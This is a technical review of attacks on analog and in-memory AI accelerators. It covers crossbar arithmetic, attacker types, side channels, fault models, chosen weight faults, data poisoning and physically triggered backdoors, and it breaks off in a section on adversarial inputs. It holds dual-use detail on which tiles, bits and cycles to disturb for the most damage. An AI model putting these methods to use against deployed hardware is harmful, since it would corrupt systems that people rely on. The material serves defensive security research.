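# Attacks on analog and in-memory AI hardware through training data and physical disturbance

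## How analog in-memory accelerators compute, and where an attacker can reach them

An in-memory accelerator is a chip that performs a neural network's multiplications inside the memory array that stores the network's weights. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they determine how the network responds to an input. An analog accelerator stores each weight as a physical quantity, usually the conductance of a memory cell, which measures how easily the cell passes current and is the inverse of its resistance. Engineers develop these chips because they could save a lot of energy, especially in equipment with limited power, such as wearables, industrial sensors and vehicles.

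Storing weights as conductances also lets an attacker change the network's behaviour physically. Heat, laser light, an unsteady supply voltage or a long series of writes to nearby cells can shift a conductance and so change the result of the computation. A dishonest manufacturer can add a malicious circuit, and a dishonest contributor of training data can corrupt the weights before they reach the chip. The better-known adversarial input is slightly altered so that an intact model misclassifies it. The attacks described here can work on unaltered inputs, because the attacker has changed the weights, the circuit or the training data.

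### Why the weights stay in the array

A conventional processor stores data in one place and computes in another, so it has to move each weight from one to the other before using it. A large network has billions of weights and uses them again for each new input. *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators* (Sapui, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, cites analyses in which fetching one number from off-chip memory can take 100 to 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic on it. An in-memory accelerator avoids most of that traffic by keeping the weights in place and moving only inputs and results.

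The usual structure for this is a crossbar, a grid of row and column wires with a memory cell at each crossing. The chip sets the conductance $G_{ij}$ of the cell at row $i$ and column $j$ in proportion to a weight, and puts on row $i$ a voltage $V_i$ in proportion to an input. By Ohm's law the current through that one cell is $V_i G_{ij}$, which is already the product of input and weight. All the cells of a column feed the same wire, and by Kirchhoff's current law the wire carries the sum of what flows into it:

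$$I_j = \sum_i V_i G_{ij}$$

If two rows carry 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and their cells in one column have conductances of 50 and 20 microsiemens, the cells pass 10 and 2 microamperes, and the column delivers the sum, 12 microamperes. All the columns do this at once, so the crossbar multiplies a vector of inputs by a matrix of weights in a single step.

Nothing checks a cell's stored value before its current is added to the column's sum. If a cell's conductance moves by $\Delta G$, the column current moves by $V_i \Delta G$ whenever that row carries a voltage. Analog designers already expect small random errors of this kind. Xiao, Feinberg and colleagues (2021) state in *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* that the expected error grows with the square root of the number of cells. Over 128 cells, it is about 11 times the error from one cell, because random errors partly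 cancel. If an attacker pushes all 128 cells in the same direction and the rows carry equal voltages, the errors don't cancel and the total is 128 times the error from one cell. A chip's tolerance of noise is therefore poor evidence that it will tolerate an attacker, which is also the premise of Sapui's thesis.

### One layer, from digital input to digital output

Real designs are more complicated, mainly because a cell can hold only a few levels that the chip can reliably tell apart. Bommana, Bishnoi and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, describe a typical arrangement in which a weight has 8 bits and a cell holds 2, so that one weight takes up four cells in a row. Take the weight 180, which is 10110100 in binary. Cut into pairs of bits it becomes 10, 11, 01 and 00, or 2, 3, 1 and 0, and

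$$180 = 2\cdot 64 + 3\cdot 16 + 1\cdot 4 + 0\cdot 1$$

The chip divides its range of conductances into four levels and programs the four cells to levels 2, 3, 1 and 0. This technique, called bit slicing, makes some cells far more valuable to an attacker than others, because a one-level change in the first cell shifts the weight by 64, compared with 1 for the last cell.

Suppose the input has 8 bits as well. A digital-to-analog converter turns it into a row voltage, and in this design the converter has a precision of only one bit. It either puts a voltage on the row or leaves it off, and it works through the bits of the input in successive clock cycles. In each cycle the currents add up along the columns, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns each column current into a number. Digital logic then shifts each number according to the rank of the input bit and of the weight slice that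 produced it, and adds the lot:

$$y_j = \sum_{b=0}^{7}\sum_{s=0}^{3} 2^b\, 4^s \sum_i x_i^{(b)}\, w_{ij}^{(s)}$$

Here $x_i^{(b)}$ is bit $b$ of input $i$, and $w_{ij}^{(s)}$ is the 2-bit slice $s$ of the weight. Only the innermost sum is analog. Each output needs 8 × 4 = 32 conversions. Digital circuits then apply the layer's nonlinear function and pass the result to the next layer.

The analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns each column's current into a number, so a disturbed current can produce a wrong number. A column of 128 two-bit cells with one-bit inputs can produce any sum from 0 to 384, and distinguishing all of these sums takes 9 bits. Most of the designs that Xiao and colleagues compare use 8 bits or fewer, and their simulations show that a network can stay accurate without a separate ADC level for every possible sum. Coarse conversion may round away a small change in current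 caused by an attack, but a slightly larger change shifts the output to the next number.

Conductances cannot be negative, so an array needs another way to represent negative weights. Some designs add a constant to every weight before programming and remove its effect afterwards. With a constant of 128, a weight of −5 is stored as 123, and digital logic subtracts 128 times the sum of the inputs from the result. Other designs give each weight a positive and a negative side and subtract the currents. In the version that Xiao and colleagues evaluate, a weight of −5 is stored as 5 on the negative side, while the positive side stays at the lowest conductance. They found that this kind of proportional mapping makes the network more resistant to cell errors. Most weights in a trained network are small, so this mapping gives them low conductances, where programming errors are usually smaller. Adding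 a constant would instead put them in the middle of the range.

*Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) simulates a chip with separate positive and negative columns. Its cells hold 4 bits, so an 8-bit weight needs two cells per sign and each output of a layer takes four columns. Crossbars are typically limited to 128 rows by 128 columns, because variation between cells and voltage loss along the wires spoil the result in larger ones. A layer of ordinary size therefore spreads over many crossbars, which designers group into tiles. In the design that Bommana and colleagues describe, no two layers share a tile. A layer with 1,664 inputs and 10 outputs fills 13 crossbars, 12 on one tile and the last on a second. Each layer thus stays in a fixed place on the chip for as long as the model is in use, which makes it easier for an attacker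 to target.

### The memories, and which of them compute in analog

Resistive memory, or ReRAM, has an insulating layer between two metal electrodes. A voltage moves ions or defects in that layer, and in the most common type, they form or break a thin conducting filament. ReRAM cells are memristors, devices whose resistance depends on past voltage or current. Phase-change memory uses heat to switch a material between a crystalline and an amorphous state (*Modeling and Simulating Emerging Memory Technologies*, 2025). The amorphous state conducts less well. Both kinds of memory can compute in analog using the crossbar sum above, and *Compiler-Driven Approximation Tuning for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2026) describes accelerators of each type. Even without an attack, phase-change cells undergo conductance drift, a change away from the programmed value, because the amorphous state becomes less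 conductive over time. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) reports devices that suppress much of this drift, with some conductance states precise to more than 6 bits.

Magnetic memory, or MRAM, stores a bit in the relative orientation of two magnetic layers, which changes the resistance between them. Sapui's thesis simulates analog computing with MRAM cells, but its experiments on a real MRAM chip use the chip as ordinary digital storage.

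SRAM holds a bit in a loop of transistors and loses it when the power goes off. It is used in both analog and digital in-memory designs. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) cites an SRAM array with ADCs on its columns and another SRAM design that computes digitally. DRAM, the main memory of most computers, holds a bit as charge on a capacitor. It can compute when several cells share their charge, an analog process with digital inputs and outputs. *PuDGhost* (2026) measures on real DRAM chips how data in adjacent rows corrupts the results.

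A chip's memory material does not determine whether it computes in analog. The chip in *DIRC-RAG* (2025) stores its data in ReRAM but loads it into SRAM cells and multiplies digitally, partly to avoid the errors of analog ReRAM. A disturbance affects such a digital design only if it is large enough to flip a bit, whereas any shift in an analog crossbar changes the sum. Because ReRAM, phase-change memory and MRAM are non-volatile, errors in them survive a restart.

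### Writing a single cell

Computing uses many rows at once, but a write has to target a single cell. This is hard in a passive crossbar, which has only a memory cell at each crossing, because current can also flow through neighbouring cells. Designers limit these stray currents with the half-voltage scheme. The controller puts the full write voltage $V$ on the selected row, grounds the selected column and holds all the other lines at $V/2$. The selected cell then has the full $V$ across it. The other cells on its row and column have $V/2$ across them, and the remaining cells have none because both of their lines are at $V/2$.

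*NeuroHammer* (Staudigl, Al Indari and colleagues, 2021) simulates a passive ReRAM crossbar with a write voltage of 1.05 volts. Half-selected cells get 0.525 volts, which is normally too little to switch them. But each write in an array of 128 by 128 cells puts that half voltage on 254 cells besides the target, and attacks exploit this by writing repeatedly.

The alternative is a 1T1R crossbar (one transistor, one resistor), in which a transistor isolates each cell and conducts only when the chip selects that cell. The transistors take up space. They also block current but not heat, and the follow-up paper *It's Getting Hot in Here* reports that NeuroHammer still works in simulated 1T1R crossbars.

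### Who the attackers are

*Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (Lillis, Cohen Hoffing and Burleson, 2023) sorts attackers into supply-chain, physical and remote. This section splits the remote group in two, because some attacks on shared hardware come from paying customers. A remote attacker, in this narrower sense, has only a network connection and can send inputs or contribute training data. A co-tenant attacker is one of several users, or tenants, whose models share the same accelerator, and can load weights and run workloads on the victim's chip without physical access. A physical attacker has the device in hand, along with whatever probes, lasers and power supplies they can afford. A supply-chain attacker works inside a design team, a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks or a factory, and reaches the chip before its buyer does.

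In-memory computing changes which of these attackers a designer should worry about. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks on conventional accelerators, beginning with the off-chip memory and the bus that connects it to the chip, where an attacker can read or alter the traffic without touching the accelerator. An in-memory accelerator that holds the whole model sends no weights over that bus during inference (when the trained model answers queries), so there is less to intercept. But many of these chips will go into equipment outside data centres, where, according to the Delft thesis *Analog CiM Security Analysis*, adversaries get physical access. Memory encryption, the standard protection for stored data, also fits these chips badly. It assumes that the chip reads data out and decrypts it before computing, but in-memory accelerators compute without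 the weights ever leaving the array, as RRAM-Info's *Peking University researchers develop OmniGuard, a two-level security framework* explains.

An attacker's knowledge is separate from their physical proximity to the hardware. Lillis and colleagues define white-box access to include reading the conductance of individual memristors, which is a strong assumption for anyone outside the manufacturer. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. In *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems*, Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues (2026) criticize device-level studies for often reporting noise or robustness without specifying the attacker's knowledge, access or goals. Without this information, the results are hard to compare with each other and even harder to relate to a real threat.

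### What each stage of a model's life exposes

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training examples to change what a model learns. An attacker can do this remotely, without access to the hardware, wherever developers collect data from the public or buy it from others.

Training often happens away from the accelerator. Wang and colleagues, for example, convert the weights of an already trained network to conductances. Some developers also simulate the chip's noise during training so that the network will tolerate its errors. Someone who controls training can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. The trigger is usually a pattern in the input, but *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) concerns backdoors triggered by a physical fault. Such an attack requires access both during training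 and while the device is running.

Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues, in *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices*, include hardware design and manufacture in the development stage, alongside the choice of model. A supply-chain attacker can insert a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit, during design or manufacture. Lee and colleagues note that a Trojan that rarely activates can pass the tests chip makers run after fabrication.

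An attacker can reach the model when someone programs its weights into the cells. An attacker who can tamper with the weight file could substitute other weights, and one with physical access to the board could disrupt the write. Sapui disrupted writes to an MRAM chip with nanosecond drops in supply voltage, and the wrong bits stayed in memory. The experiment shows that a well-timed glitch can corrupt MRAM, but because the target was an encryption key, it doesn't show how much the same glitch would harm a neural network.

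During inference, the weights are supposed to stay fixed, and a remote attacker can normally only choose inputs. A physical attacker has more options. Lee and colleagues list the conventional ones: clock or supply-voltage glitches, which make circuits miss their timing, and lasers or electromagnetic pulses, which can flip stored bits. The survey *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (2025) cites experiments with lasers on flash memory and magnetic fields on MRAM chips.

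When customers share an accelerator, one tenant may also attack another. Bommana and colleagues assume that every tenant has separate tiles and cannot see anyone else's data or weights. This isolation is logical, so heat can still pass between tiles. Their attacker chooses weights and inputs that make the attacker's own tiles draw as much power as possible, which heats the neighboring tiles. The attack doesn't require a bug in the service, because the attacker does only what a paying customer is allowed to do. *DeepStrike* (2021) is a precedent in digital hardware. It deals with cloud FPGAs, reconfigurable chips that several customers can rent at once, where tenants share the wiring that distributes power. Its attacker sees neither the victim's inputs nor the outputs, and does not know the details of the model. *PuDGhost* describes a similar risk for shared DRAM, where a tenant could write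 chosen patterns into rows next to the victim's and bias the victim's results. The interference was measured on 12 memory modules, but the attack is only inferred from those measurements.

### Attacks that only listen

The attackers described so far all change something, whereas a side-channel attacker only measures a chip's power draw, timing or electromagnetic emissions and infers secrets from them. Sorrentino and colleagues call side-channel attacks passive and fault-injection attacks active. Defences divide the same way. Kochar and Ashok (2025), in *Digital In-Memory Compute for Machine Learning Applications with Input and Model Security*, protect an in-memory design against passive side channels and bus probing, which are both forms of eavesdropping. Side channels can also help an attacker who wants to do damage, by showing which weights to disturb. Wang and colleagues simulated the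 power traces of the tiles in a ReRAM accelerator and recovered the type, order and size of the layers, which was enough to reconstruct LeNet, a small image classifier. Their attacker knows the array size and the type of ADC, controls the inputs and can measure each tile separately. Tiles that start work at the same moment probably belong to the same layer, so the traces also give a rough map of where each layer sits, which an attacker would need to aim a laser or heat a neighbouring tile. Sapui, also in simulation, recovers fixed weights. It is less clear whether anyone could use these methods to carry out a precise attack on a real chip. Wang and colleagues suggest that a stolen architecture could raise the success rate of other attacks, but they name only adversarial attacks as examples and demonstrate only the theft itself.

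## Fault models: from a physical disturbance to a wrong answer

Researchers test most attacks on in-memory accelerators in simulation, which requires a rule for what a disturbance does to the chip. This simplified rule, called a fault model, replaces the physics of a laser pulse or a hot neighbouring tile with a change to a few numbers, such as a 20% cut in one cell's conductance. The choice of fault model matters because the same network can be barely affected by one and fail completely under another.

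If a column has two cells of 50 and 100 microsiemens, with 0.2 volts on both rows, the cells pass 10 and 20 microamperes, so the column carries 30. An ADC that counts whole steps of 4 microamperes converts this current to code 7. If the larger cell loses 20% of its conductance, the current falls to 26 microamperes and the code to 6. If that cell stops conducting, the current falls to 10 microamperes and the code to 2.

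The code $c$ then enters the next layer. Suppose that layer has two output neurons, one per class, and the network picks the class with the higher score. The first neuron multiplies $c$ by 3. The second multiplies it by −2 and receives 28 from other inputs, so the scores are $3c$ and $28-2c$. The undamaged column gives 21 against 14, so the network picks the first class. The 20% loss gives 18 against 16, so the answer is the same but the lead falls from 7 to 2. The dead cell gives 6 against 24, and the network picks the wrong class.

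An accuracy test would miss the 20% loss because the answer is still right. But the lead has shrunk from 7 to 2, so a second small fault elsewhere could now change the answer. Some damage doesn't even change the converter's output. A 5% loss in the larger cell gives 29 microamperes, which the converter still turns into code 7. Errors tend to grow in deep networks because each layer adds its own deviations and later layers can amplify earlier ones. *CorrectNet* (2022) simulated random weight errors in two image classifiers and found noticeable losses of accuracy even when the errors were small.

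### What each fault model changes

A stuck-at fault fixes a cell at one conductance whatever the chip writes to it:

$$G' = G_{\min}\ \text{(stuck-at-low)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad G' = G_{\max}\ \text{(stuck-at-high)}$$

A cell stuck low usually still conducts a little. The ON/OFF ratio is the highest conductance a cell can hold divided by the lowest. With a ratio of 20 and a maximum conductance of 100 microsiemens, the stuck cell keeps 5 microsiemens, and the column carries 11 microamperes instead of 10.

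What a stuck cell does to a weight depends on how the chip represents signs. Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2024), in *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, use a pair of cells whose conductances move in opposite directions:

$$G_{\pm} = \frac{G_{\min}+G_{\max}}{2} \pm \frac{G_{\max}-G_{\min}}{2\,w_{\max}}\,w$$

The weight is proportional to $G_+ - G_-$, so if the positive cell sticks low, the weight becomes $(w - w_{\max})/2$, where $w_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of any weight. A weight of zero becomes $-w_{\max}/2$, a large error in a network whose weights are mostly small. In designs that leave one cell of the pair idle at low conductance, the same fault in the idle cell barely changes the weight. *Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses and Enhancement for RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Accelerator* lists seven outcomes when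 one cell of such a pair sticks, and two of them leave the weight unchanged. A simulation that counts every faulty cell as a faulty weight therefore overstates the damage.

A bit flip turns a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. If the bit has rank $k$ in an unsigned binary number, the weight changes by $2^k$:

$$w' = w \pm 2^k$$

In a crossbar of two-state cells, a flip changes a cell's conductance from high to low or from low to high. If the two states in the example are 50 and 100 microsiemens, a flip in the cell with the higher conductance leaves a current of 20 microamperes.

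Drift is a gradual change, and its models come in multiplicative and additive versions:

$$G' = G\,e^{\theta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad G' = G + \Delta G$$

*CorrectNet* applies the multiplicative version directly to the weights, so a 20% drop in a weight corresponds to $\theta = -0.223$. *NeFT* (2023) adds a separate, normally distributed error to each cell. Multiplicative drift barely changes a cell with low conductance, but additive drift can be larger than a small weight.

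These models usually treat each cell's error as independent. *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) adds a shift common to every cell on the chip, which in simplified form gives

$$G_i' = G_i + \Delta G_{\text{chip}} + r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the part that varies from cell to cell. If the chip subtracts the currents of paired cells, a common additive shift cancels. A common multiplicative loss remains, and it shrinks every weight by the same factor. Heat from a neighbour's workload reaches many cells at once, so a model with independent errors suits it badly.

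Some disturbances add current to a column without changing any cell:

$$I_j' = I_j + \Delta I(t)$$

*Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) simulates laser light that produces such a current. In the example, an extra 6 microamperes raises the current to 36 microamperes, which is read as code 9, for as long as the pulse lasts. In accelerators that process an input one bit at a time, the effect on the output also depends on when the pulse arrives. In the 8-bit design described earlier, an error of one code shifts the output by $2^7 \times 4^3 = 8{,}192$ if it occurs during the cycle for the highest input bit and in the column for the highest weight slice, but by only 1 if it occurs in the lowest cycle and slice.

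Faults can also sit outside the array. An ADC with a wrong gain $a$ or offset $b$, and a step of $\Delta$, produces

$$c' = \left\lfloor \frac{a I_j + b}{\Delta} \right\rfloor$$

One output bit of the converter may also stick. If the highest bit of code 7 (binary 111) sticks at 0, the result is 3. A neuron circuit applies the function $f$ to the sum $z$. Common fault models set its output to zero or shift its threshold by $\delta$, which gives $y' = f(z-\delta)$. *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier studies in which faults in neurons, peripheral circuits and communication links changed a network's behaviour, so a study that damages only the cells omits other faults that can affect the network.

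| Two-cell column at 0.2 V | Current (µA) | ADC code |
|---|---:|---:|
| No fault | 30 | 7 |
| Larger cell loses 20% | 26 | 6 |
| Larger cell stuck at zero | 10 | 2 |
| Smaller cell stuck at 100 µS | 40 | 10 |
| Larger cell flips to 50 µS | 20 | 5 |
| Both cells gain 10 µS | 34 | 8 |
| Pulse adds 6 µA | 36 | 9 |
| Highest bit of a 3-bit ADC code stuck at 0 | 30 | 3 |

The rows that exceed code 7 assume a converter with at least four bits.

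### How long a fault lasts and how far it reaches

A transient fault, such as the extra current from a laser pulse, ends when the disturbance ends. A persistent fault stays in the cell until the chip rewrites it. A permanent fault remains even after a rewrite, and a cell with this kind of fault is usually called stuck. An attacker has to time a transient fault to the target query, whereas a persistent fault affects every later query that uses the cell.

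The output alone doesn't show which kind of fault has occurred. Code 2 in the example could come from a drifted cell, which a rewrite would repair, or from a permanently broken one. One cause can also produce both kinds. *Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses* reports that higher temperatures increase both the variation in ReRAM conductances and the rate of stuck cells.

Faults also differ in how many outputs they affect. A fault in one cell changes only one column's sum. An error of $\Delta V_i$ in a row's voltage changes every column's sum, by $\Delta V_i G_{ij}$ for column $j$. A column fault corrupts the same output for every input, and a tile fault can corrupt many of a layer's outputs at once. Faults may also cluster. *Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses* models stacked arrays that run hottest in the middle by making the fault rate depend exponentially on a cell's distance from the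 centre.

### One flipped bit or many small shifts

If a disturbance in digital memory flips the top bit of an 8-bit weight of 180, the weight drops to 52. The error is large but confined to one bit, and an error-correcting code can detect it.

In an analog array, the sum changes just as much when all the inputs equal 1 and 128 weights in one column each shift by one unit in the same direction. The pattern of the shifts matters far more than the size of any one shift. Shifts in random directions would mostly cancel, as described earlier. If every cell on the chip loses 2%, all the columns shrink together, so the highest score may well stay the highest.

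Small analog shifts are also harder to detect. *Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses* points out that ordinary error-correcting codes don't apply to the analog circuit, and that comparing each cell's conductance with its target is very slow. A check that tolerates normal programming error would pass all 128 cells in this example.

### Random faults in logic-in-memory hardware

Logic-in-memory is a digital counterpart of the analog crossbar. It builds logic gates inside the array from two-state memristors, so it needs no ADC. It suits binary neural networks, whose weights and inputs are all +1 or −1. If a 1 stands for +1 and a 0 for −1, the product of two values is their XNOR, a logic operation that gives 1 when its two inputs match. When $p$ of $n$ such operations give 1, the sum of the products is $2p-n$. One wrong XNOR result therefore changes the sum by 2, however important the weight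 is.

*Fault Injection in Native Logic-in-Memory Computation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Staudigl, Fetz and colleagues, 2023) presents FLIM, a simulator for studying faults in this hardware. Its predecessor, *X-Fault* (2022), injects faults into individual memristors and is too slow for large networks. FLIM instead injects faults into the results of XNOR operations, each of which takes four memristors. It prepares a mask that marks the faulty operations and applies the mask to each layer's output. On a graphics processor, FLIM ran 66,754 times faster than X-Fault's estimated speed, but it models the hardware in less detail.

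The researchers first tested a binary version of LeNet, which reads handwritten digits with 97.62% accuracy without faults. They damaged one layer at a time and repeated each experiment 100 times with new random fault positions. Stuck-at faults did more harm than bit flips in every layer, even though a flipped result is always wrong and a stuck one is sometimes right by chance. This may be because a stuck result always pushes the sum in the same direction. Bit flips hurt the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, more than the dense layers, which do the final classification.

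Staudigl and colleagues also tested faults that appear only on every $n$-th operation, and accuracy returned to about its original level once $n$ reached four. On 40-by-10 crossbars, faulty columns did more damage than faulty rows, which they attribute to the hardware running XNOR operations in parallel along columns. They then injected faults into nine larger networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and stuck-at faults again did more damage than flips. They compared the simulator's fault placement with X-Fault's and its fault-free results with those of ordinary software, but did not test the simulator against physical devices. All the fault positions were random, so the results show tolerance of wear and environmental noise.

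### Chosen faults

Yan, Hu and Shi (2022) compared random errors with deliberately chosen ones in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*. They assumed a chip that programs its cells by write-verify, in which it writes a cell, reads it back and corrects it until the value is close enough. In their model, this leaves every weight within 0.03 of its target. They drew 100,000 random sets of errors within that limit and recorded the lowest accuracy. Then they searched within the same limit for the set that lowered accuracy the most.

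The search uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the output. Accuracy changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot work on it directly. The search instead uses a smoother measure based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes. It adjusts all the weight errors together to make the network misclassify as much of the test set as possible, while a penalty keeps the largest error within 0.03.

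| Network and images | No errors | Worst of 100,000 random sets | Chosen errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LeNet, MNIST digits | 99.12% | 97.34% | 7.35% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31% | 60.12% | 4.27% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14% | 88.77% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23% | 25.33% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75% | 43.98% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.06% |

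For LeNet, the search took 5.5 minutes and the random trials took 900 minutes. The search left most of the weights either unchanged or shifted by the full 0.03. The damaged LeNet's average confidence was 0.90 on the digits it got wrong and 0.47 on those it got right, so a monitor that flagged low-confidence answers would have been more likely to flag the correct ones.

Random trials miss these failures because there are so many weights. If an attack needs only 100 weights to move in particular directions, the chance that a random draw moves all 100 correctly is $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the average from random trials can look settled after 100,000 runs without revealing the extremes. It also accepts that the worst combinations may be extremely rare, and suggests judging designs by the accuracy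 that all but the worst 1% of cases reach. That standard is sensible for manufacturing variation but offers little reassurance against an attacker, who doesn't have to wait for a rare combination to occur by chance.

The zeros in the table still overstate what an attacker could do today. Yan and colleagues studied the worst case of manufacturing error, using a search that sets each weight's error separately. An attacker using heat or voltage glitches has far less control. The results suggest how much damage small errors could do, but it is harder to determine how much control an attacker needs.

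Lv, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Enhanced Attacks Against RRAM-based Neuromorphic Computing System*, simulated an attack that changes far fewer weights. The attacker picks one image and a false label for it, and tries to keep the network's other answers unchanged. The method, EFI, finds the parameter in each target layer with the strongest influence on that image, adjusts it, and then adjusts more parameters until the network gives the false label. In the last two layers, this took an average of 40 changes for LeNet on handwritten digits and 20 for a larger network on CIFAR-10. An older method with the same aim needed 1,170 and 198 changes. EFI reduced overall accuracy by only 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points.

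EFI exploits errors that are already in the chip. These networks were trained to tolerate normal ReRAM variation, and it had not lowered their accuracy, but EFI failed when the researchers simulated the same networks without that variation. This fits the two-neuron example, where a harmless-looking drift cut the lead from 7 to 2. I would not take EFI's failure to mean that an accurately programmed chip is safe, because the older methods were designed for conventional networks without such errors. EFI also assumes an attacker who knows the whole model, has located the deviating cells and can set each chosen parameter to a particular value.

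Targeting only a region of the chip requires much less. In *ARMOR-IMC*, Chowdhury, Zand and Salehi (2026) simulated a three-layer digit classifier on magnetic memory cells with resistances of 5 and 15 kilohms, and flipped bits by changing those resistances. When they flipped bits at random across the arrays, accuracy fell from 69% to 66.25% with 5% of bits flipped, and to 23.25% with 25% flipped. They then confined the flips to one tile of 32 by 32 cells at a time. In the first layer, which fills 52 tiles, accuracy stayed near 61% even at flip rates of 50% to 90%. In the last layer, which fills only three tiles, accuracy fell to 30% at a flip rate of 50% and to 17% at 90%.

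The last layer has 840 of the network's 58,920 weights, and its dimensions imply that no tile holds more than 320 of them. Flipping half of a tile therefore damages about 160 weights and lowers accuracy by 39 percentage points, while randomly flipping 5% of weights across the network damages nearly 3,000 and lowers accuracy by less than 3 points. The flips within the tile were also random, so an attacker would only need to choose the tile. However, the classifier was weak even before the flips, and each tile test used only 100 images, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues respond by moving important weights to more reliable tiles, a form of fault-tolerant mapping.

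The most sensitive layer varies between studies. In Yan and colleagues' LeNet, the search concentrated on the convolutional layers and the final layer. FLIM's bit flips also hurt convolutional layers most, whereas in ARMOR-IMC, which has no convolutional layers, the final layer was the most sensitive. Convolutional layers reuse each weight across the whole image, and the final layer feeds directly into the answer, so a single wrong weight in either has a larger effect on the output. An attacker would need to test the particular network before choosing which layer to target.

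### Which fault models rest on measurements

Models of ordinary programming error have the best support. Yan and colleagues chose their 0.03 limit to match published results for write-verify, and *NeFT* justifies its range of conductance errors with write-verify measurements. *Uncertainty Modeling of Emerging Device-based Computing-in-Memory Neural Accelerators* (2021) reports that write-verify can bring this error below 1%, although accuracy can still drop noticeably. Lv and colleagues took the size and distribution of their ReRAM variation from an earlier paper. *CorrectNet* offers its multiplicative formula only as an example.

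Even when the size of the errors is realistic, their independence is an assumption. Yan and colleagues make this assumption as a proof of concept and acknowledge that fabrication defects are correlated across a chip. A physical attack would probably produce correlated errors too, because it acts on neighbouring cells or a shared power supply.

Researchers mostly choose the rates of stuck cells and flipped bits as test settings. Joksas and colleagues tried 10% and 20% of cells stuck low, Chowdhury and colleagues raised the flip rate from 5% to 25%, and FLIM also sweeps its rates. These tests show how a network responds to a given amount of damage, but do not establish that an attacker could cause it. For repeated writes, Sorrentino and colleagues note that NeuroHammer uses a deterministic device model and includes no measurements on a physical crossbar. Sapui's MRAM experiment used real hardware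 but provides no measured error distribution for an analog network's weights.

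## Adversarial inputs on the same hardware, and faults that strengthen them

An adversarial input might be a slightly altered photograph of a stop sign that makes a car's classifier read it as a speed limit sign. Several studies have found that such inputs work less well on analog hardware, because noise and circuit errors change what the network computes. Other studies have used the same errors to make the attacks stronger.

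### What each attack changes

A trained classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into a label, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. If the correct label is $y$, someone who wants an adversarial input keeps $\theta$ fixed and looks for a small change $\delta$:

$$f_\theta(x+\delta)\neq y \qquad\text{with } |\delta_i|\le\epsilon \text{ for every pixel } i$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change hard to notice. An $\epsilon$ of 4/255 allows each pixel's brightness to change by up to 4 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

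A fault attack leaves the input alone. It changes the weights by $\Delta$, or changes the circuit so that it computes a different function $f'$:

$$f_{\theta+\Delta}(x)\neq y \qquad\text{or}\qquad f'_\theta(x)\neq y$$

Data poisoning happens before there are any finished weights to disturb. Training picks the weights that minimise the loss $L$, a measure of the network's error, over a dataset $D$. The attacker adds examples $P$ (or alters existing ones), and training arrives at different weights:

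$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D\,\cup\, P} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)$$

In a crossbar, an altered input changes the first layer's row voltages for one query, but a changed conductance can affect every query until someone rewrites the cell.

| | Adversarial input | Fault attack | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Control of an input, and either knowledge of the model or many queries | Influence over the chip's heat, light, power supply, writes or manufacture | A way to add or alter training examples |
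| How long the effect lasts | One query | Until the disturbance ends, or until a rewrite or repair | Until developers retrain on clean data |
| Whose inputs it affects | Only those the attacker alters | Any user's inputs that pass through the faulty part | Any user's inputs, on every copy of the model |

Attackers can limit the effect in the last row to particular inputs. EFI, the weight attack described earlier, targets a single image, and a backdoor affects only inputs that contain its trigger.

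### Why analog errors get in the attacker's way

Most attackers find $\delta$ from the gradient of the loss, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would increase the network's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is stronger. It takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each one, and uses a projection $\Pi$ to bring the image back within the limit:

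$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

To attack an analog chip this way, the attacker needs the gradient of the network as the chip actually computes it. Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020), in *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, write the real output current as $I_{\text{ideal}}-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the error from wire resistance and cell variation. Treating the loss as proportional to that current, they get an FGSM step of

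$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x (I_{\text{ideal}}-\gamma)\big)$$

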